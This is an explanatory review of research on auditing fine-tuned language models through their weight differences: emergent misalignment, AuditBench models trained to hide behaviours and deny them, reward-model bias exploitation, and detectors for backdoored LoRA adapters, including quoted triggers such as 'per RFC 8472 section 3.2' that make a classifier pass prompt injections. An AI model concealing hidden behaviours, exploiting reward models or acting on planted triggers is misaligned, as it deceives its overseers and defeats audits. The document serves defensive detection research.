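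The model could count the b's in the fine-tuning strings by counting the a's and adding one. This shortcut correctly gives five for a string with four a's and five b's, but it also gives five for a string with four a's and nine b's. Running the model on strings like those in the fine-tuning data would therefore not reveal the shortcut. Strings that break this pattern do reveal it, and models with little earlier practice counting b's failed on them.

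Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. When they fine-tuned at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the ability to count a's. A linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the model's intermediate activations. The weight difference contains the wrapper but not the counting, which is most of the computation, because subtracting the base model's weights removes it.

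They found the same pattern in language models that write short children's stories. They used several methods to fine-tune the models to stop writing plot twists. One method left twists in 12% of stories, but 30 steps of training on stories with twists raised the share to 56%. A control model that had seen no twists in pretraining also started at 12% but reached only 31% after the same training. The fine-tuned model had kept much of its ability to write twists, even though its stories no longer showed it.

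Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. At a higher learning rate, some models lost part of the old ability, and when the training data ruled out the shortcut, the attention pattern could change. Lee and colleagues also note that DPO spread its changes across the whole network, whereas these wrappers were confined to a few places. They suspect the difference comes from DPO's penalty for moving far from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

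### Better entity tracking after training on arithmetic

Fine-tuning can also improve an ability that the training data never mentions. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B sentences such as "The apple is in Box F", covering seven boxes, and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The base model answered 66% correctly, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, answered 82%. A decoded weight difference would probably have suggested numbers and sums, and not the improvement that the box questions revealed.

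In the base model, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 attention heads that matches the full model's accuracy when they replace the output of each head outside the circuit with its average. Some heads in the circuit find where the text mentions the right box and pass that position to others, which use it to fetch the object.

Without adjustment, the same 72 heads reached 73% accuracy in the LoRA model and 72% in the fully fine-tuned model, nearly nine-tenths of what each model achieves with all its heads. Random circuits of the same size scored about 1%. Separate searches showed that fine-tuning had enlarged the circuit in each arithmetic model to 175 heads. The larger circuit roughly contains the original 72 heads and works in the same way.

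To locate the improvement, the researchers ran a fine-tuned model and the base model on the same question and copied the outputs of selected attention heads into the base model. Copying the heads that fetch the object raised the base model's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped, but less.

This confirms that the base model can use the fine-tuned heads' outputs, and that the improvement reaches the answer through the heads that fetch the object. It does not show that fine-tuning changed those heads' weights, because a copied output also contains the effects of changes earlier in the model. Ranking the heads by the size of their weight changes might give a very different list.

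### Different bad advice, similar activation directions

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to misbehave broadly after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. Researchers discovered it when models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code praised dictators and recommended crimes. It also appears in the models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice that researchers used in testing the Activation Difference Lens. A decoded weight difference might suggest only code or medicine, so researchers need to ask the model about other subjects to find the wider change.

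On such questions, the activation differences of separately trained models look alike. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) examined three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. They shared an activation direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 expected by chance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared insecure code with toxic answers and with refusals of the same toxic requests. The activation direction on which insecure code and toxic answers agreed most was also the one on which insecure code differed most from the refusals.

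The original model already contains something like this direction. Nadaf ran the model on identical answers after a system prompt that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious, then subtracted one set of activations from the other. Repeating this across four subject areas gave sets of directions with an average overlap of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 expected for random ones.

Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a new fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers was 0%, compared with 27.7% without the intervention, and removing random directions made no difference. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so it may just have blocked the training. Adding the directions to the original model is stronger evidence because it produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers without fine-tuning, while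 a random vector of the same size had no such effect.

Studies of individual features agree that fine-tuning can work through existing features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that bad training data from many subject areas activates features for misaligned characters, most importantly one for a "toxic persona". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared activations in four open models before and after fine-tuning and found increases in features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers and brought misaligned models almost back to normal.

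The base model also influences which questions get bad answers. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted a fine-tuned model's alignment scores on different questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They also found that the activation shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts. An auditor may therefore be able to see the shift without knowing the exact subject of the training data.

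### Whether the weight differences are also similar

Similar activation shifts do not require similar weight differences. Suppose fine-tuning on medical advice adds one singular direction to a matrix, and fine-tuning on financial advice adds another. The cosine similarity of the two weight differences is then

(u(medical)·u(financial)) × (v(medical)·v(financial))

where the u's are the output directions and the v's the input directions. The input directions come from the training texts, which differ. If the output directions have a similarity of 0.9 and the input directions 0.1, the weight differences have a similarity of only 0.09. Yet a general question that reaches both input directions would shift both models in nearly the same way. Comparing only the output directions would reveal the match.

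Even that comparison could fail, because fine-tuning may have changed different layers in the two models, or only their reading matrices. A change to a reading matrix can activate units that already write along the shared direction. Consistent with this, Nadaf removed the persona directions from the weight gradient during training, and the share of misaligned answers stayed at about 27%. Nadaf also used a linear approximation to estimate how strongly a weight change favours misaligned answers. The weight differences of the three misaligned models scored lower than a single training step on harmless chat, so this estimate would have missed them.

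Other evidence suggests that the fine-tunes have more in common. Nadaf cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on different misalignment tasks updated overlapping parts of the parameter space. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads that push activations towards misalignment in three LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Of 368 heads, three ranked among the top five in all three models. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after they replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the base model.

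| Training data | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts and one training run per subject. They are also partly interchangeable between models. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one to another restored 59% to 119% of their average effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. But Haseeb and Tahir note that a head's output also reflects changes earlier in the network, so their results do not show that fine-tuning changed the same weights in each model.

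Comparing LoRA's two thin matrices, A and B, directly can also mislead. Multiplying B by any invertible r × r matrix and A by its inverse leaves the update BA unchanged, so the same update can come from very different A and B. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked the cosine similarity of A and B between successive training steps and found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment. Because this result concerns how a single model changes over time, it gives little evidence about whether models trained on different subjects end up with similar updates. A direct test would compare BA across such models, first as whole matrices and then by their output directions alone. If the explanation is right, similarity should be low for the whole matrices and, at least in some layers, much higher for the output directions.

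## Experiments that cut, restore or shrink the weight difference

Preference training makes language models less toxic mostly through tiny changes to very many hidden units. A method that examines one matrix at a time can miss such changes. Suppose a model has 64 matrices that write to the residual stream and, on some prompt, fine-tuning makes each of them add 0.05 along the same direction, for a total of 64 × 0.05 = 3.2. Suppose each matrix also contains an unrelated change of strength 0.5, ten times as large as the shared one, along its own direction.

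In every matrix, the unrelated change is ten times as strong as the shared one. With a few more unrelated changes of intermediate strength, the shared direction would drop out of the 4 or 20 directions per matrix that auditors usually keep. Decomposing all 64 weight differences together, as one wide matrix, merges the 64 small shared pieces into one of strength 0.05 × √64 = 0.4, but this still ranks below all 64 unrelated changes.

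The square root appears because the decomposition does not depend on whether one prompt activates all the pieces at once. The pieces' contributions add up in the residual stream, so if a prompt activates all of them, the activation difference is 3.2 along the shared direction and 0.5 along each of the others. The shared change is then easy to see, but the 3.2 component is absent on prompts that do not evoke the behaviour.

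Researchers test whether a real behaviour is concentrated or spread out in the weight difference by altering that difference, adding the altered version to the base model and measuring what the model does. They can keep only the strongest directions, delete entries at random, round the entries, or rescale them.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

The most direct evidence for concentration comes from AuditBench, a set of 56 models that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built to test auditing methods. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users or opposing AI regulation. Some models learned the behaviour from synthetic documents that describe it, others from chat transcripts that demonstrate it. A second round of training then taught them to conceal it when asked. According to Anthropic, the more effective of two concealment methods cut the confession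 rate to below 2%.

*SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* tries to make 56 LoRA fine-tunes reveal their hidden behaviour by replacing each weight difference with its largest singular component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. The study then asks each modified model 15 questions that invite a confession. GPT-5 reads the answers and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeds if one of them is right.

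| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions before concealment training | Successful audits after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 59% | 85–98% |
| Transcripts | 10.5% | 18–38% |

One behaviour is giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. When asked to confess, the full model responded with generalities. The cut model responded that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing it with different personas. This response came close to naming the trigger, which the auditor had not mentioned.

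On the transcript models, the cut was no better than ordinary prompting, which succeeds about 40% of the time. The study offers two explanations. Documents state the behaviour in words, so the model can describe it, whereas a model trained on transcripts may never have learned a description. At best, the cut returns the model to its state before concealment training, and the transcript models rarely confessed even then. The weight differences also have different shapes. The study measures this with the stable rank:

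stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

A stable rank of 2 means the strongest direction accounts for half of the matrix's squared size. Most values were between 1 and 2, but the transcript models had higher values than the document models.

Success also depended on the behaviour. The cut worked well for overt behaviours, such as deferring to users or forming an emotional bond with them, but poorly for several that appear only in particular contexts, such as data poisoning. Backdoors also appear only in particular contexts, so this result is discouraging for anyone looking for one.

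The study's hypothesis is that the strongest direction holds the behaviour and the weaker ones hold the concealment, but the results do not establish this. Concealment may instead be fragile, so that any damage to the weight difference would break it. Shrinking the whole weight difference, or deleting the strongest direction and keeping the rest, would help distinguish the two explanations. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also found that exaggerating the difference between two models' next-token scores worked as well as the cut, so comparing outputs could also reveal these behaviours.

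AuditBench suits the method because each model has a single hidden behaviour. The study also tried a model trained to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. This model's weight differences have much higher stable ranks. With one direction per matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the biases. With two or three directions, it identified three biases, but it suspected that reward models were involved only with three directions.

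Some backdoors are also concentrated in a few directions of the weight difference. *ProjLens* (2026) examined backdoors in the projector, the component that converts image features into inputs for a language model. Removing the strongest direction of the difference between a poisoned projector and a clean one often weakened the backdoor considerably. But the attacker had changed only one small component, and subtracting the clean projector removed much of the legitimate training from the difference. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite related evidence from full models, in which safety fine-tuning changed the activations most along the strongest directions of the weight difference.

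### Using the whole weight difference

Contrastive weight steering, introduced in 2025, keeps every direction and tries to cancel the irrelevant ones. Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on the same narrow set of questions. One copy learns to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other learns the opposite. Subtracting their weights gives

w = θ₊ − θ₋

and adding a multiple of w to a related model strengthens or weakens the trait. In the example of the 64 matrices, both copies might contain the same unrelated change of 0.5, but opposite changes of 0.05 along the shared direction. The subtraction removes the first and doubles the second.

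On questions unlike the training questions, weight steering worked better against sycophancy than activation steering, which adds a direction to the activations. The advantage was greatest in changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. Another test used a model that never refused school maths problems, and the goal was to make it refuse harmful requests phrased like those problems. Weight steering achieved this, but activation steering based on the same data did not.

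The vector w can also be used to detect whether a model was fine-tuned on the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. With a few exceptions, the cosine similarity between w and the model's weight difference showed this without any prompt on which the model misbehaved. Nadaf's estimate, which used a linear approximation, had failed at a similar task. w may work better because it comes from completed fine-tunes, so it includes changes that a linear approximation at the starting point leaves out.

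Comparing whole weight differences can pick up changes that are too weak to see in any one matrix. Suppose two fine-tunes share the 64 small changes and nothing else. Their cosine similarity is

(64 × 0.05²) / (64 × (0.5² + 0.05²)) ≈ 0.01

Two random vectors with a billion entries would typically have a similarity of about 0.00003, so a similarity this small can still be meaningful. But real fine-tunes share other things too, such as a chat format, and harmless pairs can easily exceed 0.01. The comparison therefore needs harmless reference models and an example of the behaviour the auditor is looking for. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses both kinds of reference to score fine-tunes for harmful compliance from their weights alone.

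A behaviour can be confined to a small set of components, even if ordinary fine-tuning would spread it more widely. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) restricts contrastive steering to a circuit selected for its effect on refusals. On Gemma-3-4B, steering through every linear layer had to be scaled up by 50% before the model refused harmful requests nearly as often as it did with the restricted version.

### Deleting most of the entries

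Earlier work on compression had shown that much of a weight difference is redundant. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, which deletes a randomly chosen share p of the entries and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p). After 90% of the entries were deleted, the internal vectors of the tested models still had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the originals.

DARE works best on changes that are spread across many entries of the weight difference. If 10,000 entries each contribute 0.001 to an output, their total is 10. DARE keeps about 1,000 of them at random and makes each ten times as large, so the total is still about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If a single entry contributed the whole 10, the total after DARE would be zero nine times out of ten and 100 the rest of the time.

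Without the rescaling, the total in the example would fall to 1, and the models in the study usually did worse. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that the deletions must also be unrelated to the product of each weight change and the gradient of the loss, which approximates the change's effect on the loss. If the deletions removed mostly helpful entries, rescaling the remaining entries by a common factor could not correct the bias.

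*BitDelta* (2024) keeps only the sign of each entry in the weight difference, replacing the entry with +α or −α, where α starts as the average absolute change in the matrix. It then adjusts the values of α so that the compressed model's token scores match those of the fine-tuned model on sample text. On tests of truthfulness and school maths, the compressed models scored within one or two points of the fine-tuned models. For such tasks, the direction each weight moved evidently matters much more than how far it moved.

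Both methods treat the weight difference as many small contributions, whereas the cut on AuditBench keeps a single direction per matrix. The results are compatible, since a single direction can involve every entry of a matrix. But LoRA limits the rank of the weight difference in advance. Biderman and colleagues (2024) found that full fine-tuning produces weight differences of much higher rank than the usual LoRA settings allow, so results from LoRA models may not carry over to fully fine-tuned ones.

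### Rank, sparsity and size

Researchers call a weight difference small in at least three senses: it has low rank, changes few entries, or has a small norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). A difference can have any one of these properties without the other two, as some possible changes to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix show.

| Change | Entries changed | Rank | Norm | Strength of the top direction |
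|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry rises by 0.01 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Every entry moves by 0.01, up or down at random | 100% | 1,000 | 10 | about 0.6 |
| Every diagonal entry rises by 0.01 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| One entry rises by 10 | 0.0001% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The changes in the first two rows have the same entry size and the same norm, but the top direction is about sixteen times as strong in the first, where the entries follow a common pattern. Keeping only the strongest directions would capture all of the first change and almost none of the second. The third change affects very few entries but has the highest possible rank.

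Exact rank is also fragile, because it counts every direction with nonzero strength. Rounding the weights of a merged LoRA model adds a tiny error to nearly every entry. This can raise the rank of the weight difference from 16 to several thousand, but it hardly changes the stable rank and has no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour.

None of these quantities measures the effect on behaviour. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) compared the size of the weight difference with the change in behaviour across ten training runs. The correlation was 0.54, which is not statistically significant with so few runs, and both supervised control models had larger weight differences than both models trained with DPO. Ranking directions by strength can also mislead. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*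 (2026) found that cutting the weakest directions from the output matrices of ten models could raise the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 nats more than cutting random ones, though it tested whole matrices rather than weight differences.

### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after this training. They counted a weight as unchanged if it had moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers, left 6% to 15% unchanged.

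In the four models Mukherjee and colleagues checked, the weight differences had few nonzero entries but, on average, more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, much like the diagonal matrix in the table. They then repeated two training runs with every weight frozen except those that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to those from the first runs and did slightly better on the tests. The researchers attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on such text also changed few weights, while DPO on unfamiliar text changed more than 90% of the weights.

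Later work traced much of the sparsity to rounding. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. A typical step of reinforcement learning moves a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded value changes only after roughly 26 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% of the rounded values stay the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise found little sparsity in the 32-bit weights kept during training.

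The weights of a base model and a suspect model released in BF16 therefore give an incomplete record of training. This matters little to the auditor, because changes lost to rounding do not affect the released model either. But the number of changed weights reflects the learning rate and number format more than how many weights received updates during training.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count of unchanged weights with a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight. Between 36% and 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, and at most 19% after supervised fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. They argue, however, that reinforcement learning does favor certain parts of the model, and that rounding only makes this visible. Five training runs from the same base model, with different data and algorithms,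 changed many of the same weights.

Reinforcement learning changed the base model's principal weights, which are the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each original matrix, less often than chance would predict. It also barely rotated the strongest directions of the original matrices, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more. When Zhu and colleagues scrambled the coordinates of two layers without changing the model's function, the overlap between the weights changed in that run and those changed in an unscrambled run fell to chance in those layers. The structure of the base model evidently determines where the changes go.

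This may explain why Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor failed on some models trained by reinforcement learning when it took its directions from the suspect model's full weight matrices. If training leaves the strongest original directions almost unchanged, an auditor has to subtract the base model's weights to see what changed.

### One amplified direction

Although these weight differences have nearly full rank, one direction per matrix can reproduce most of the improvement in reasoning. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest piece of each weight difference and rescaled it to the norm of the original:

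ΔW(new) = (‖ΔW‖ / σ₁) × σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

When Cai and colleagues kept only the strongest direction of the weight change, the resulting models averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. The same cut did much worse on models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by imitating a stronger model. This does not contradict Zhu and colleagues, because their principal directions belong to the base model's matrices, and the strongest direction of the change can lie well away from those.

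The figure of 99.17% slightly overstates how much of the improvement the method recovers, because it is a ratio of accuracies. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, for example, the model before training would already score 75%. A score of 99% would then mean recovering 96% of the improvement, which is still impressive.

The rescaling matters more. If the strongest direction holds 4% of the squared size of the weight difference, rescaling makes it five times as strong as it was in the trained model. The experiment then shows that an amplified version of this direction is enough to improve reasoning, not that the trained model relies on it. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the other directions hold almost all of the squared size, and that the strongest direction would be too weak to have an effect without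 rescaling. On AuditBench, by contrast, a stable rank below 2 means that the strongest direction already holds more than half of the squared size. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) also found that the strongest direction was more dominant after LoRA training than after full fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues tested what else the cut changes. The table gives their scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

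| Test | Instruction-tuned model | After reinforcement learning | Strongest direction only, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 78.7 | 78.2 | 74.6 |
| General knowledge | 74.6 | 74.3 | 71.2 |
| Harder knowledge questions | 45.0 | 52.9 | 49.6 |
| Safety | 78.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |

Three other models trained only by reinforcement learning also lost about four points on safety. Ye and colleagues conclude that the weaker directions preserve the model's other abilities. Yet on three of the four tests, the cut model scored below the instruction-tuned model, which has none of these changes. Losing the weaker directions cannot alone explain those lower scores. More likely, amplifying the strongest direction does some damage that the weaker directions offset in the fully trained model.

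They also trained a rank-1 LoRA update on the same kind of task and compared it with the strongest direction from full training. The two matrices had a cosine similarity near zero, but their output directions were more similar than their input directions were. This would be expected if separate training runs learn similar output directions but different input directions, as the models with emergent misalignment may do.

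### Why surviving a cut proves little

A behaviour can survive a cut even if it used the removed part. In the example of the 64 matrices, suppose the behaviour appears whenever the total along the shared direction is above 2. Restoring any 20 of the matrices to their base values leaves 44 × 0.05 = 2.2, so the behaviour survives. An auditor could repeat this with a different 20 each time and conclude that every matrix was unnecessary, even though the behaviour comes entirely from these matrices. Similarly, Khilar's backdoor survived when every scanned weight was restored, because other layers could carry it.

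DARE deletes 90% of the entries and scales up the remaining 10% to compensate. The model's good performance therefore shows only that the deleted entries were replaceable, even though they contributed nine-tenths of the effect in the original model.

What these experiments detect also depends on the tests used. The cut that preserved reasoning lowered safety scores, which testing reasoning alone would not have revealed. The compression studies measured only average performance on ordinary tasks, so a rare backdoor could survive or disappear undetected.

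A direction in the weight difference is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it alone to the base model produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it from the fine-tuned model eliminates the behaviour. Strong evidence that the behaviour is concentrated in that direction requires both results, at the original strength, along with random cuts of the same size for comparison. Most of the studies here report only one of the two results.

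### A small backdoor in a large fine-tune

An attacker would probably hide a backdoor in a fine-tune that also teaches something useful. *SilentCall* (2026) examined models with hidden tool calls, where an agent uses software without showing it. It compared each model with a harmless one trained by the same recipe on the same data, minus the poisoned half. For each, it measured how far the distribution of weights moved from the base model in the tensor that moved most. The poisoned version moved 2.20 times as far as the harmless one for Qwen3-4B and 1.46 times as far for Qwen3-8B. On 500 prompts without the trigger, the ratios for activations were only 1.04 and 1.20.

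The weights gave the clearer signal, but only when compared with those of a harmless version of the same model. An auditor who receives one model from a stranger can't make that comparison. The harmless 8B model's weights had changed about four times as much as the poisoned 4B model's, so no single threshold would work for both. The harmless version was also trained on half as much data as the poisoned one, so a fair comparison has to match the number of training steps.

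The poisoned share of the training data was also very large here, as it was for the backdoors of Petrowitsch and colleagues, where it ranged from 20% to 50%. If the share fell to 0.1%, the backdoor's directions would face more competition from legitimate changes, but they would not shrink in proportion, because training keeps strengthening the backdoor until it changes the answer whenever the trigger appears.

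How much this matters depends on the form of the legitimate changes. If they were random, with a typical size of ε in each entry of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, their norm would be 4,096ε, but their size along their strongest direction would be only about 128ε. A backdoor confined to one direction would rank first even if its norm were 5% of theirs, or about 205ε. But real training also produces strong directions, and a few dozen stronger than the backdoor's would push it off a short list. A backdoor spread over 64 matrices would be even harder to find, since each matrix would need to hold only a small part of it.

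The existing evidence on small shares of training data is indirect. OLMo's few Midjourney prompts had a detectable effect on its weight difference, but they were not a backdoor. Adding ordinary text to the training data weakened the activation shift in other models, but those models had no trigger.

A direct test would keep a backdoor fixed, reduce its share of the data in steps, say from 50% to 0.1%, and measure at each step how well the weight and activation readouts find it. Nobody appears to have run this test. Each step would need a matched control and a check that the backdoor still works, because missing a backdoor the model never properly learned is not a failure of the readout. Repeating the test with both LoRA and full fine-tuning would show whether the concentration seen on AuditBench depends on LoRA's limited rank.

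## Detectors tested on large collections of models

Weight changes vary so much between models and training recipes that no fixed threshold separates suspicious changes from ordinary ones. Researchers instead fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model, plant backdoors in some of them, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weight changes. An auditor can then use the classifier to screen a new model without running it on any text.

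Training a classifier on a collection of models to detect backdoors assumes that the models it later checks will resemble that collection. If an odd word triggers every backdoor in the collection, and every model has the same size and training recipe, the classifier may have learned features specific to that word, size or recipe. Testing it on more models from the same collection cannot reveal this.

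*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) used a linear classifier to detect backdoors in both image and language models. The classifier scores each model by a weighted sum of numbers taken from its weights. The test models came from a public 2022 competition and from TrojAI, a US government programme on backdoor detection. The programme's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has separate sections on detectors that overfit and on how a model's capacity relates to detection accuracy, and both problems also matter for the newer detectors.

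### A classifier for LoRA adapters

People usually share LoRA fine-tunes as adapters, small files that contain only the matrices A and B. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to screen these files for backdoors. It computes five statistics for the weight difference of each of the four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) at one layer, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the adapter is poisoned.

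The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for each statistic used alone, averaged over the four matrices. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. A statistic can have a high AUC here whether poisoning raises or lowers it.

| Statistic | Definition | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
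|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top strength | σ₁ | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Norm | square root of the sum of squared entries | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Concentration | p₁, where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy | −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, low when few directions dominate | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis | high when a few entries are extreme | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

The shape of the update is a better sign of poisoning than its size, which is of little use. The most useful statistic differs between the three models, so Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each. They trained each classifier on 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each kind. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

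The adapter's layer affected how well the two groups separated more than its rank did. On a combined measure of separation, adapters at layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, while those at layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74. At layer 21, scores ranged only from 0.61 to 0.79 for ranks from 8 to 32. The main test therefore used layer 21.

This setup is easier than a real audit in several ways. The adapters changed only one layer, so the backdoor had to be there, whereas most published adapters change many layers. The test used the same two triggers as training, the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". The harmless adapters were trained on ordinary datasets for tasks such as coding and question answering, and none was trained on the trigger phrases paired with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues' matched controls showed how much comparison with such controls can change the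 interpretation. The perfect score shows that the classifier recognises new copies of two known attacks, which is useful if attackers reuse them.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested adapters with a realistic share of poisoned training data (1%, 3% or 5%) and measured how a token readout weakens as that share falls. They decoded the strongest output direction of the Llama adapters and looked for a form of "HACK", the backdoor's payload, among the top 20 tokens. Its average rank was 4.75 at a 5% share, 9.59 at 3% and 20.35 at 1%. A rank of 21 means the word was missing from the list. At 1%, it was almost always missing, but the classifier still detected the adapters from the shape of their updates.

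### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

A different statistic worked perfectly on a small model and then failed on a larger one from the same family. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters to detect prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in a model's input. A backdoored adapter labels an attack as harmless if the attack begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for the trigger to work every time.

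Lelle's adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, or 196 in all. For each matrix, Lelle divided the norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries, which makes matrices of different shapes comparable:

size = ‖BA‖ / √(rows × columns)

The best statistic was the standard deviation of these 196 sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, it was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters than in any of the four clean ones, for an AUC of 1.000. At 7 billion parameters, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters, the AUC was 0.645, meaning that the statistic correctly ranked 49 of the 76 possible pairs of a clean and a poisoned adapter.

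The table compares several statistics, including results from a small test on Llama 3.2 1B with three adapters of each kind.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the sizes | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.56 |
| Average size, all matrices | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Average size, MLP matrices | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Average size, attention matrices | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |

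In the 7-billion-parameter model, chance variation between training runs obscured the effect of poisoning. Each run's random seed determines the adapter's starting weights, the order of the data and which examples are poisoned. Poisoning raised the statistic by only about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model.

Part of the fall in AUC may come from backdoors that rarely worked. Six of the 19 poisoned 7B adapters were trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and their triggers worked on average 6% and 26% of the time, respectively. But the three adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had triggers that worked 96% of the time, and they had the same average on the statistic as the clean adapters. Four clean adapters are too few to estimate either AUC precisely, but the clean and poisoned adapters clearly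 overlap at 7B.

Lelle's results also show that concentration in a few directions is not a general sign of a backdoor. On Qwen 1.5B, measures of concentration scored between 0.52 and 0.64, while the size of the update detected backdoors well. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the reverse. Their poisoned and harmless adapters had learned different tasks at a single layer, while Lelle's had all learned the same task across the whole network. Either difference could explain the disagreement, so a statistic chosen on one collection may not suit another.

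A threshold calibrated on adapters of one rank can fail on adapters of another. The threshold Lelle calibrated at rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. An auditor can account for this because the adapter's configuration file gives the rank, but the file does not usually show how much the sizes vary between seeds.

The size of an update was also a poor guide to which matrices carried the backdoor. Poisoning increased the update most in the MLP gate matrices, by 2.9%, compared with 1.9% in the down projections. While running a poisoned 1.5B adapter, Lelle then swapped in a clean adapter's outputs for one kind of matrix, in four neighbouring layers at a time. At the most effective layers, replacing the gate outputs cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 10%, and replacing the down-projection outputs cut it to 3%.

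A behavioural test transferred better across models. Lelle tried about 40 phrases at the start of known injection attempts and measured how much more effective the best phrase was than the average phrase at getting the attempts labelled harmless. A threshold set on Qwen 1.5B correctly classified all seven adapters tried at 7B and all four on Llama. Only two of these 11 adapters were clean, so the results provide little evidence about false alarms.

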